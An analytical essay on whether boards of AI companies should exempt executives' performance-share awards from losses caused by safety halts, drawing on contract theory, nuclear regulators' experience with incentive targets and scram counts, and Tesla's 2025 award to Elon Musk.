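# Exempting Safety Halts from Executive Pay Penalties at AI Companies

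## How executive shares vest and how a safety halt reduces them

Large companies pay their senior executives partly in salary and largely in shares, and boards often hold back some of those shares until the company reaches goals for revenue, profit or share price. At an AI company, executives can lose shares under this arrangement if they order a safety halt, which means stopping or delaying the training, release or operation of an AI system because of the harm it might do. AI companies made several safety halts in 2026. A halt may reduce the company's earnings and cause it to miss its goals, so the executives lose shares for a decision that the board may well have wanted them to make.

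A board could try to remove the penalty in advance by stating in the pay terms that losses from a safety halt do not count against executives' performance goals. The effect of such a term depends on how executives come to own their shares.

### From grant to vesting

A performance share award gives an executive shares only if the company meets set goals within a set period. In the United States, these awards are usually performance stock units, which are rights to receive shares later. Awards with a three-year period have dominated long-term pay at US public companies, according to *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026), a review of pay trends by the law firm A&O Shearman. Performance-based awards spread widely after 2011, when the Dodd-Frank Act introduced regular shareholder votes on executive pay.

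When a company grants shares to an executive, its compensation committee, the directors who set executive pay, chooses a target number of shares, the goals, and a scale that converts results into shares. Under a typical scale, the executive earns no shares for results below a minimum, the target number for meeting the goal, and more for beating it. At the end of the performance period, the committee compares the company's results with the goals and certifies how many shares the executive has earned. Those shares vest, meaning her right to them becomes final, and the rest lapse.

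Sometimes the committee makes a metric adjustment, which means it changes a measured result or a goal before it calculates the payout. For instance, if the company sold a division halfway through the period, the committee might lower the revenue goal by the amount the division would have brought in. An exemption for safety halts would be the same kind of adjustment, made for a halt instead of a sale.

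A small committee of directors usually has the final say on a chief executive's pay. In a sample described in Compensation Advisory Partners' *The Board's Role in CEO and Director Compensation* (2025), the compensation committee approved that pay at 72% of companies and the full board at 26%, while the remaining 2% divided the task. The consultancy cautions that giving this authority to only three to five directors raises their reputational and legal risks. Committee members who forgave a goal missed because of a safety halt would face the same risks.

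### What the shares depend on

Some share awards have no performance goal and vest over time as long as the executive stays at the company. A&O Shearman note that Amazon has long paid its executives mainly this way, with share units that vest over five years or more. A safety halt doesn't reduce the number of shares in these time-based awards, though it may lower their value. Such awards may become more common. In November 2025 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, stopped expecting companies to attach performance goals to most of their share grants.

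Operating goals concern what the business does, such as its revenue, its earnings, or the number of products it delivers. A halt sets back these goals more directly than any others. A developer that holds back a model for four months loses four months of that model's sales, and if the performance period ends during the delay, later sales do not help the executive meet them.

Market-value goals depend on what investors think the company is worth, so a halt affects them only through investors' reaction, which is harder to predict than lost sales. Some awards set a target for the company's total market value. Many more use total shareholder return, which is the change in the share price plus dividends, and often rank it against the return at similar companies. A company that halts alone is likely to fall in that ranking, but its rank may hardly move if all its competitors halt too.

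Some awards require both kinds of goal at once. In January 2026 the board of SpaceX, a "rocket-and-AI company" (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), granted Elon Musk up to 1 billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. They vest only if SpaceX reaches market-value targets and establishes a self-sustaining colony of at least one million people on Mars. Roughly 300 million more shares depend on market value and on data centers in space that deliver at least 100 terawatts of computing capacity. Musk's 2025 award at Tesla also pairs the two kinds of goal. A&O Shearman rightly treats these packages as outliers. Because the SpaceX award has no deadline, a six-month halt would only postpone Musk's shares, provided he still works for the company when it reaches the goals. Under an ordinary three-year award, the same halt could eliminate a large part of the payout.

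### The loss that an adjustment can reach

A safety halt can make the company miss a goal, so fewer of an executive's shares vest. It can also lower the share price, and then she loses money on shares she already owns outright. No vesting term can protect those shares, because they are not subject to vesting.

In a hypothetical example, an executive owns 1 million shares and has a performance share award of 100,000 more. The award pays in full if revenue over three years reaches $50 billion and pays half at $45 billion. The payout rises in a straight line between those two points, and the award pays nothing below $45 billion. Without a halt, the company would have had $50 billion in revenue and its shares would have traded at $100. The halt costs the company $4 billion in revenue and lowers the share price to $95.

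| | No halt | Halt, no adjustment | Halt, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that the committee counts | $50 billion | $46 billion | $50 billion |
| Shares that vest | 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of the vested shares | $10.0 million | $5.7 million | $9.5 million |
| Value of existing holdings | $100 million | $95 million | $95 million |
| Executive's total loss | none | $9.3 million | $5.5 million |

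The adjustment restores 40,000 shares, worth $3.8 million at the new price. The executive is still $5.5 million poorer than she would have been without the halt, and nearly all of that loss is on shares she owned before the period ended. If she owned only 50,000 shares, the halt would cost her $4.55 million without the adjustment and $0.75 million with it. The exemption therefore offsets a much larger share of the loss for a hired executive early in her tenure than for a founder with a large stake.

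### Which AI developers this concerns

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI and have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX joined them in June 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on November 19, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private but preparing to list.

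Anthropic (2026) published its executive pay terms in the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the main figures. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei each received 1,717,000 restricted stock units in June 2025, another 2,374,010 in February 2026 and 537,430 in July. The 2025 units vest quarterly. Both also hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and the options they received in 2025 vested monthly. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three.

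None of the terms reported from the filing includes a goal for revenue, profit or market value. Anthropic's units do have what the company calls a performance condition, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that it required only that the registration statement for the share offering take effect. Before November, a safety halt that delayed the listing would also have delayed vesting. Now that the company has listed, the condition no longer applies. On these terms, a halt at Anthropic would not reduce the number of shares its top executives receive, so an exemption would be unnecessary.

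Anthropic's compensation committee could change that with the next round of grants, since it is free to attach goals to future awards. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee, according to Financial Express. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and would not bend to business pressure, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A later award with a revenue goal would work against that promise unless it made some allowance for halts.

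Existing holdings matter far more to Anthropic's founders than any award. Dario Amodei owns about 240.6 million shares, according to Mint's *IPO*, an account of the founders' stakes. The three grants of units described above come to about 4.6 million shares, or $384 million at the offer price of $83. At that price, a fall of just under 2% would cost him as much on his existing shares as losing all those units. He cannot easily avoid such a loss, because Anthropic forbids its executives to hedge their shares and, as The Tech Portal reported, the co-founders must wait up to 365 days after the listing before they can sell. For someone in his position, the financial reason to avoid a halt is its effect on the share price, and a metric adjustment does not remove that reason.

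Much less is public about OpenAI. The company submitted its IPO paperwork to the SEC confidentially in June 2026, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026), so the filing has not made any executive pay terms public. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said the listing would wait until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

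In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", as quoted in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He chose "time-discounted revenue" as the company's "north star", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. The memo set priorities, not executive pay, and OpenAI's board may choose quite different goals for its executives. But if the board used this measure in a share award, safety halts would count heavily against executives. Discounting usually means that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives, so a halt would lower the result even if every delayed sale eventually went through.

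The same Mint article, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, flat since September and around 20% below the company's internal goal. If executives' shares had depended on that goal, the compensation committee would have had to settle how much of the gap came from OpenAI's safety halts and how much from ordinary weakness in sales.

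### How rarely pay plans mention AI

Few companies have written AI into executive pay in any form. The consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026, the documents in which public companies explain executive pay to shareholders before the annual meeting. The June version of its *AI in Incentive Plans* (2026) reports that 58 companies, or 2%, had some AI element in their incentive plans. Of those 58, 12% (about seven companies) used an explicit AI metric, 60% included AI in broader technology or transformation goals, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

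Companies that include AI in executive pay mostly reward executives for getting it into use. One industrial company in the review based roughly 5% of its annual plan on how widely its business adopts and uses AI. People interviewed for Agenda's article *AI is cropping up in exec comp in interesting ways* worried that badly chosen metrics could lead executives to rush. The closest thing to a safety goal among Pearl Meyer's examples is one executive's individual goal of setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks.

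The 2% figure, however, is a poor guide to how many executives would lose shares in a safety halt. Pearl Meyer points out that many companies probably expect the benefits of AI to show up in their existing revenue and profit goals. The costs of stopping would show up there too. At a company that sells access to AI models, an ordinary revenue goal is in effect an AI goal, even if the pay plan doesn't mention AI. The count also leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, where the issue is most pressing, because neither was public when Pearl Meyer did its review.

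An exemption would therefore have to apply to ordinary financial goals, and only to shares that have not yet vested. The question is whether a board can commit, when it grants performance shares, to excluding the loss from a safety halt when it measures results, and whether it can define the halt and the loss tightly enough that executives cannot use the exemption to collect shares for ordinary failure.

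## The case for exempting safety halts from pay penalties

The case for an exemption starts from the claim that pay influences whether executives order a safety halt. Executives can lose shares if a halt makes them miss a performance goal, so they have a reason to avoid halting even when it is justified. The board learns little about how well they did their jobs from a goal missed this way, so it gives up little by restoring the shares, and executives become more willing to halt when they should. The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the board learns little, because bad management may be the reason a company needs to halt.

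### How pay affects the decision

Boards grant performance shares to change what executives do. A board that expects a revenue goal to make executives pursue revenue should also expect it to make them reluctant to give up revenue.

The problem is worse because the board can measure sales far better than it can measure accidents that never happened. A chief executive has to increase sales and also prevent the company's systems from doing harm, but if her shares depend on sales alone, spending a week on safety tests leaves her less time to earn them. The board could pay her for safety too if it found a good measure, or it could weaken the reward for sales where sales and safety conflict. An exemption does the second for halts only, so the pressure remains in smaller decisions, such as whether to shorten a round of tests.

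One objection is that pay hardly matters to executives who are already rich, care about their reputations and may sincerely fear what their systems could do. The halts by AI companies in 2026 may seem to support this, but they are weak evidence about the effect of performance goals, because Anthropic's reported awards had no financial goals and OpenAI's terms are not public.

Another objection is that a halt doesn't always reduce pay, since a company may make up the lost sales before the performance period ends. That isn't a reason to reject an exemption, because the committee would restore shares only if an executive had lost shares because of the halt.

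### What a halt reveals about an executive

The claim that a board should ignore some losses has a basis in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose work is hard to observe. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an owner who sees a result but not the effort behind it. The result depends partly on effort and partly on chance. Tying pay to the result encourages effort, but it also makes the worker bear the cost of bad luck. Under the best contract, the worker's share s of a result x satisfies this condition:

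G′(x − s) / U′(s) = λ + μ × (fₐ / f)

G′ and U′ are the values that the owner and the worker place on one more dollar, and λ and μ are constants, with μ above zero. The term f is the probability of the result at the expected level of effort, and fₐ is the change in that probability when the worker tries slightly harder. The ratio fₐ / f therefore measures what the owner can infer about effort from the result. The worker should earn a bonus for results that harder work makes more likely and bear a penalty for those it makes less likely. If effort makes no difference to the probability of a result, the ratio is zero and the contract should include neither a bonus nor a penalty for it.

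Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the worker's actions, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. A compensation committee that knows why revenue fell short has such information, and wastes it if it looks only at revenue.

Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. Suppose the owner stops the machine after a week because a flood is approaching. The short run is no evidence of how well the repairman worked, so docking his pay would be pointless. But if she stops it because he left a guard loose, the stop is strong evidence of poor work, and a contract that ignored it would reward him for carelessness.

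Safety halts can resemble either case. A developer might stop a release because outside researchers have discovered a danger that affects every company's models, or because its own executives cut the security budget. Nuclear power offers some evidence that stoppages can reflect management. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* found that rates of emergency shutdowns differed significantly between plants of similar design and age. Those differences make it hard to treat every shutdown as bad luck, though they don't prove that some managers were worse than others.

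Even so, the board can't assume a halt is a bad sign. Careless executives create more hazards, but they may also be less willing to stop when one appears. Suppose a careful executive faces a serious hazard in 10% of performance periods and halts in 90% of those. A careless one faces a hazard in 30% of periods and halts in 30% of those. Each halts in 9% of periods, so a halt alone doesn't help the board tell them apart. The cause of the halt does help, which is the reason for a fault exclusion, a provision that denies the exemption when the company's own failure made the halt necessary.

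Boards often pay executives for results outside the executives' control. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) defined luck as observable shocks to performance beyond the chief executive's control. They found that pay responded as much to a dollar of profit from luck as to any other dollar. They also found that better-governed firms paid their chief executives less for luck, which fits the view that some chief executives had gained control of the process that set their pay.

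This finding only partly supports an exemption. It suggests that good boards separate performance from circumstances, but an exemption for halts would adjust pay for one kind of bad luck and not for good luck. If a rival halts and its customers switch to the company, executives may earn extra shares for sales they did nothing to win. To be consistent, a board that adds back revenue lost in the company's own halts should also subtract revenue gained from other companies' halts.

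A halt isn't luck in Bertrand and Mullainathan's sense, because the executive chooses it, even if the hazard behind it is beyond her control. Shielding her from chance therefore can't fully justify an exemption. The board must also want her to make this choice without regard to her own shares.

*The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), which extends Holmstrom's result, gives boards a reason to leave their contracts unchanged. It shows that the gains from more precise measures fall toward zero as the conflict of interest between owner and manager weakens, which might justify paying for luck.

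If executives would order justified halts anyway, an elaborate exemption would bring the company little benefit. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) studied a worker whom the owner must pay both to produce a project and to announce honestly when it is ready. They found that the severity of the conflict of interest helps determine which information belongs in the contract. An AI executive is in a similar position, since the board relies on her both to build the system and to report honestly if it is dangerous. The exemption is most useful when the board has the least reason to expect an honest report without it.

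### When a self-interested executive would halt

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much an exemption could change an executive's incentives. Suppose she has an unvested performance share award worth V and existing holdings worth S. If she halts, she keeps a fraction r of the award, and her existing holdings lose a fraction d of their value. If she continues, an accident makes both the award and the holdings worthless with probability p. The model assumes that she knows all these numbers and cares only about her own money.

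Continuing is worth (1 − p)(V + S) to her on average, and halting is worth rV + (1 − d)S. Halting is worth more when:

p > [(1 − r)V + dS] / (V + S)

The right-hand side is her threshold, the lowest risk of disaster at which halting pays. In the table below, the award is worth $100 million, she keeps 60% of it if she halts without an exemption, and the share price falls by 10%. A full exemption raises r from 0.6 to 1.

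| Executive | Existing holdings | Threshold without exemption | Threshold with full exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hire | none | 40% | 0% |
| Established executive | $400 million | 16% | 8% |
| Founder | $10 billion | 10.3% | 9.9% |

The exemption halves the threshold for the established executive but makes almost no difference for the founder, because the fall in the share price costs her $1 billion and the lost part of the award only $40 million. Her existing holdings are worth about half as much as Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic at the offer price.

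The formula leaves out the fall in the value of the award shares. If those shares also lose 10%, the established executive's threshold is 17.2% without the exemption and 10% with it. A full exemption then gives every executive a threshold of 10%, however many shares she owns. An ordinary shareholder has the same threshold, because he loses 10% for certain if the company halts and everything if the accident happens. By this calculation, a full exemption gives executives the same financial reason to halt as the company's other owners have.

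However, shareholders' interests differ from the public's. A 2% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $500 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion. Avoiding that loss could easily justify a halt that costs the company $4 billion, but 2% is far below the risk at which the established executive would halt, even with the exemption. In the basic model, the exemption changes her decision only if the risk is between 8% and 16%.

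The range can be much wider for a short halt when the company is close to a minimum goal. In the earlier example of an award with a $45 billion minimum, an executive whose company is heading for $45.2 billion would earn 52,000 of her 100,000 shares. A halt that reduced revenue by $0.3 billion would leave her with none, so r in the model would be zero. If the halt lowers the share price by only 1%, the established executive's threshold is 20.8% without the exemption and 0.8% with it. An exemption is therefore most useful when a brief halt barely affects the company's value but eliminates its executives' award shares.

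An overgenerous exemption could reward needless halts. If r is above 1, the executive earns more from the award by halting than by continuing. A needless halt is then profitable for the new hire, who has no other shares to lose. The established executive also loses $40 million on her existing holdings, so she breaks even at r = 1.4 and would gain $10 million from a needless halt at r = 1.5. r could exceed 1 if the committee added back more revenue than the company lost by halting, or if it used the halt as a reason to forgive a goal that the company was going to miss anyway.

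### Rivals, timing and other omissions

The model assumes that a halt removes the danger. If a competitor continues with an equally dangerous system, the executive may give up her shares and still suffer the disaster. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of causing an accident that wipes out her wealth even if she halts. The established executive's threshold for halting then rises from 16% to 20.2% without the exemption and from 8% to 12.6% with it.

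Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this rivalry in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

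Fudenberg and Koh don't test pay terms, because the firms in their model maximize profit and have no separate executives. Their result still implies a limit on what an exemption can achieve. An exemption can bring an executive's interests closer to her company's, but if the company itself gains from racing, she will still have a reason to race.

An executive who can sell her shares before an accident has less to lose by continuing. If the accident would destroy only half her wealth, her threshold for halting doubles, to 32% without the exemption and 16% with it. Risk aversion lowers the threshold, because in this model only continuing is a gamble.

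The model also leaves out salary, legal liability, the chance of losing her job, and conscience. It treats the decision as hers alone, though directors and regulators may force it. Nobody at an AI company knows p precisely, and an executive who is sure her system is safe won't halt it, whatever happens to her shares. The model also holds p fixed, whereas a real executive can reduce it through earlier precautions, and an exemption might weaken her motive to take them.

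### Output targets at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a useful test because regulators and companies argued for years about whether financial targets discouraged safety shutdowns. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used *Task IV.F* of its action plan to examine whether a utility's finances affected safety and when an operator might be tempted to cut corners.

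By 1990 several state regulators were rewarding or penalizing utilities based on how well their power plants performed. Many of these programs used the capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant generates as a share of the most it could generate. That October, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a draft policy statement for public comment. *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* (Chilk, 1990) records their view that such programs should not give a utility a reason to keep running a plant that needed to be shut down for safety. Chairman Kenneth Carr voted to publish the draft but thought the statement was unnecessary at that time.

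NRC staff sent the commissioners a final version in May 1991. In *Final Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation* (1991), they warned that a utility might rush work, take shortcuts or put off a maintenance shutdown to meet a target. They singled out two features of the state programs:

- Sharp thresholds, where a utility that narrowly missed its target had to pay much or all of the cost of replacement power.
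- Short measurement periods, which drew attention away from long-term reliability.

Executive share awards can have both features if they set a minimum goal and their performance period ends soon after a halt. NRC staff suggested setting a broad range of acceptable results that would bring no reward or penalty, and using a rolling average over three or four years that allowed for refueling outages and bad weather. Allowing for an outage is much like a board adjusting a metric for a halt.

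North Carolina came closer still to an exemption. Its regulator told the NRC that it did not automatically penalize a utility for missing a target if the utility could show that it had run its nuclear plants prudently.

The statement is weak evidence that incentives kept unsafe plants running. The staff believed that the programs had little influence on reactor safety, and they cited no case in which a target had delayed a necessary shutdown. Most of the state regulators that commented said that rational programs did no harm, though they had an interest in defending their own programs. Many utilities wanted the NRC to discourage the programs unless evidence showed that they promoted safety, but utilities stood to lose money under them.

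The comparison with executive pay is also imperfect. The state programs affected a utility's managers only indirectly, through the company's income, whereas a performance share award affects the person who makes the decision and so could have a stronger influence. But an exemption would address only the delayed shutdowns that worried the NRC, not the rushed work or shortcuts while the system keeps running.

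NRC staff also opposed tying rewards to the agency's own safety ratings. They feared that a utility would try to raise its scores instead of fixing the problems behind them. Paying AI company executives for good safety ratings could have the same effect, which is one reason to consider removing a penalty for halts instead of rewarding good ratings.

### Counting emergency shutdowns

A second dispute concerned the scram, an emergency reactor shutdown that either automatic systems or an operator can trigger. The NRC tracked how often each plant had one, since frequent scrams suggest that something is wrong. The industry worried that operators might hesitate to order a scram if they knew it would count against the plant.

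Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, made this argument to the NRC in September 1989. His letter appears in Taylor (1989), *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. The institute had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned unplanned automatic scrams. Pate reported several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to shut a reactor down by hand, but acknowledged that he could not directly attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC.

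Pate's most concrete example was a plant where the NRC had pressed managers to reduce their backlog of repair orders, and staff became reluctant to file new ones. When the institute's inspectors visited, an exceptionally large share of the defects they found were missing from the repair system. If he was right about the cause, the pressure to cut the backlog had discouraged people from reporting problems. A revenue goal could likewise discourage an AI company's staff from reporting a hazard that might lead to a halt.

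Pate's own figures also illustrate the value of counting scrams. Between 1980 and 1988, unplanned automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5, while the industry tracked them and worked on their causes. He wanted plant managers to use the numbers but did not want regulators to turn them into a source of pressure. James Taylor, the NRC's acting executive director, told the commissioners that staff generally disagreed that the numbers were being misused, but planned to clarify their guidance.

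The argument came up again in March 2000, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of a new performance indicator. The commissioners' votes appear in NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000). Chairman Richard Meserve noted that even plant owners seemed to disagree about whether the problem mattered in practice. Commissioner Nils Diaz wanted the agency to consider why an operator had shut down a reactor, not just count the shutdowns.

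NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) then set out a six-month trial of an alternative indicator, which counted unplanned shutdowns by any method if they took no more than 15 minutes. During the trial, the old and new indicators captured the same eight events. But when staff reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that the new indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of them, but the working group could not find an equally simple solution for the other seven. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that the agency kept the old indicator because the new one did not remove the possible reason to hesitate.

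Boards face a similar difficulty. If they ignore every halt, they also discard evidence about how executives manage risk, while a narrower rule needs definitions that work in unexpected cases. Diaz's suggestion avoids some of this difficulty because a board can keep a full record of halts, examine the cause of each, and still decide that an executive should not lose shares over a justified halt.

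The NRC still counts manual scrams. The trade association's latest request, set out in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), is to drop a separate indicator for scrams with complications because the main count already covers them. The industry's willingness to rely on that count suggests that it can tolerate whatever deterrent the count creates. This is only modest reassurance about executive pay, because the usual consequence of a scram is closer inspection of the plant, not a personal loss of millions of dollars. Reactors also have automatic systems that can shut them down if an operator hesitates, whereas delaying a profitable AI release usually depends on people.

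## Exemption clauses boards already use, and the rules they must meet

Boards already write terms that excuse executives from some missed goals. For example, the performance share award that the carmaker Tesla granted to Elon Musk in September 2025 lets him earn shares even if Tesla puts too few robotaxis on the road, provided the cause was outside the company's control. That clause would probably apply to a regulator's ban, but probably not to Tesla's own decision to stop the cars for safety, which is the kind of decision an exemption for AI safety halts would need to cover.

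### The forms a clause can take

An exemption clause can change the measured result, the goal or the time allowed, or it can waive the goal. The board can specify the change when it grants the award or let the compensation committee decide later. The table applies each type of clause to the earlier example of a $50 billion revenue goal and a halt that costs $4 billion, and assumes the halt lasts four months.

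| Form of clause | What happens after the halt |
|---|---|
| Exclusion fixed at grant | The committee leaves out items that the award listed in advance, such as refunds to customers |
| Later discretion | The committee decides whether to change the result or the goal, and by how much |
| Deemed achievement | The committee treats the $50 billion goal as met |
| Add-back | The committee adds $4 billion to reported revenue |
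| Clock extension | The company gets four more months to reach $50 billion |
| Reset goal | The board replaces the $50 billion goal with a lower one or a different kind of goal |

Exclusions are the easiest clauses to apply. For Musk's earnings goals, Tesla counts profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and gains or losses on digital assets, among other items. The committee can find each of these in the accounts and remove it without making an estimate. But most of the loss from a safety halt comes from missed sales, which the accounts don't record. If a board added "safety halts" to its list of exclusions, it might protect executives from the cost of refunds and repairs but not from the lost revenue.

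An add-back can cover lost revenue, but somebody has to estimate the amount. Tesla's award to Musk includes a simpler adjustment for acquisitions and spin-offs. If Tesla buys a company that earned more than $2 billion over the previous four quarters, every earnings goal that Musk has not yet met rises by the amount that company earned. If Tesla spins off a business of that size, the goals fall in the same way, so Musk gets no credit for earnings that Tesla buys and no penalty for earnings it gives up. Lowering a goal by $3 billion has the same effect as adding $3 billion to the result. Tesla can base these adjustments on the business's past year of earnings, but an AI model that a company held back before release has no past sales.

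Deemed achievement avoids the need to estimate the revenue lost to a halt, but it can pay too much. The award in the earlier example paid 50,000 shares at $45 billion of revenue and 100,000 at $50 billion. Suppose the company was heading for $46 billion, and a brief halt reduced that to $45.5 billion. An executive would earn 55,000 shares with no adjustment and 60,000 with an accurate add-back. Under deemed achievement she would earn all 100,000, which is 40,000 more than she would have earned without the halt.

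If the committee decides on an exemption after the halt, it can avoid both problems, since it can look at what happened first. However, an executive considering a halt can't know whether the committee will grant the exemption. If she expects it to refuse, she has the same reason to keep going as she would with no exemption.

### Tesla's clause for events outside its control

Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk consists of about 424 million restricted shares in 12 equal parts. He earns each part only if Tesla reaches a set market value, from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meets enough of 12 operating goals. The first part requires any one goal, the second any two, and so on up to all 12. He has ten years from September 3, 2025 to earn the shares, and they vest only if he stays for at least seven and a half years from that date.

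Four of the operating goals concern products:

- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight are earnings goals, which start at $50 billion over four quarters and rise to $400 billion.

The exemption in section III(C) of the agreement applies after a "Covered Event", which is any event outside Tesla's control that has a "substantial adverse impact" on its ability to reach the goal for software subscriptions, robots or robotaxis. A setback to vehicle deliveries or earnings alone does not qualify.

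The agreement gives two groups of examples. The first is government action or inaction, expressly including enforcement policies, that prohibits or restricts the design, manufacture, sale or operation of the driving software, the robots or the robotaxis. Musk could therefore seek relief if regulators ban robotaxis or fail to approve them. The second is natural disasters, wars, pandemics and similar events that impair Tesla's operations. The list is not exhaustive, and relief is not automatic, since the agreement states only that such events "may qualify".

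Even after a Covered Event, Musk must meet three more conditions. He cannot use the clause until after September 3, 2028, the third anniversary of the grant. He must still be chief executive or hold another approved executive role in charge of product development or operations. And Tesla's average market value over the past 30 days, the past six months and the past year must each reach the level set for the relevant part of the award. The usual market value test uses only the 30-day and six-month averages, so the clause replaces unmet operating goals with a longer test of market value.

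The clause does not require anyone to calculate how much harm the event did or to prove that Tesla would otherwise have reached the goal. Suppose a two-month ban in 2027 badly disrupts the robotaxi business, and in 2034 Tesla still has only 200,000 robotaxis because customers prefer a rival's. The wording does not clearly stop Musk from relying on the 2027 ban. Directors acting in good faith might well refuse, but they would have to base their refusal on the purpose of the award, because the clause sets no time limit.

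The decision belongs to Tesla's board or one of its committees, acting through a majority of directors with no personal interest in the matter. Section III(D) gives them "final authority" to decide whether Musk has met the operating goals, but they must act in good faith and may not unreasonably withhold approval. Section 12 of the attached terms sets out the directors' general powers and makes their good-faith decisions binding on Musk, the company and anyone else with an interest. Section III(D) mistakenly cites section 11, which covers a notice printed on share certificates, but the error is probably harmless.

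### How many goals the clause forgives

The agreement is unclear about how much a Covered Event excuses. Its heading refers to the "Deemed Achievement of New Product Goals", the goals for software, robots and robotaxis. This suggests that if an event held back only the robotaxis, the directors should treat only the robotaxi goal as met. The clause also says one event may affect more than one of these goals, which would hardly matter if one event excused everything.

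The operative sentence is broader, making a part of the award eligible "despite not meeting the required number of Operational Milestones", with no limit on how many can be missing. Read literally, it could let one Covered Event excuse every missing operating goal, including the earnings goals, as long as Tesla's market value was high enough. The heading can't be used to narrow that reading, because section 15 of the attached terms rules out using captions to interpret the agreement.

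To see how much money depends on the answer, suppose that in 2031 Tesla has been worth $5 trillion for over a year, which is enough for the first seven parts of the award. It has met four operating goals, and a ban has held back its robotaxis.

| | Operating goals that count | Parts of the award Musk earns |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | 4 | 4 |
| Narrow reading | 5 | 5 |
| Broad reading | No minimum | 7 |

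The narrow and broad readings differ by two parts of the award, or about 70.6 million shares. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a pay consultancy's summary of the award, lists a share price of about $1,547 for a $5 trillion Tesla. For each share that vests, Musk must give up $334.09, the price on the day of the grant, so the disputed shares would be worth about $86 billion to him at that valuation.

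The narrow reading seems closer to the clause's purpose, since a robotaxi ban is a poor reason to excuse a missed goal for robots. But on that reading the clause never excuses a missed earnings goal, even if the ban caused it. A clause written this way would not help an AI company whose executives have only a revenue goal.

### Three ways to stop a robotaxi fleet

Suppose Tesla's robotaxis sometimes fail to detect pedestrians at night, and the whole fleet stops for a year while engineers fix the software. Whether the clause helps Musk depends largely on who decided to stop the fleet.

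A regulator's order to ground the fleet fits the first group of examples because it is government action that prohibits operating robotaxis. A year off the road would probably be a substantial setback. Tesla's directors might question whether the order was outside the company's control if Tesla's own software caused it. But the clause doesn't exclude events that are the company's fault, so Musk could argue that the order qualifies regardless of its cause.

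If Tesla stops the fleet on its own initiative, he has a much weaker case, because that decision is within the company's control. He could reply that the hazard was the outside event and the stop was a response to it. That might persuade the directors if criminals had found a way to hijack a supplier's component, but not if Tesla had written the faulty software.

The hardest case is one in which a regulator warns Tesla that an order is coming and Tesla grounds the fleet before it arrives. A published enforcement policy that restricts robotaxis would fit the clause's wording. A private phone call is harder to describe as action that prohibits or restricts anything, even if it left Tesla with little choice. Musk would have a stronger case if the regulator had put its demand in writing.

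The clause can excuse a missed operating goal but never a market-value shortfall, and its one-year average makes a temporary fall in value count against him for longer. Suppose Tesla is worth $3.6 trillion, drops to $3.0 trillion for three months after the fleet stops, and then recovers fully. The fourth part of the award requires $3.5 trillion. The six-month average would return to that level five months after the recovery, while the one-year average would take ten.

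Keeping this test benefits shareholders, since Musk earns shares under the clause only if the company's value has held up. Similarly, in a takeover, none of the operating goals apply and the award depends only on the company's value. But the clause doesn't protect an executive who expects a halt to lower the share price.

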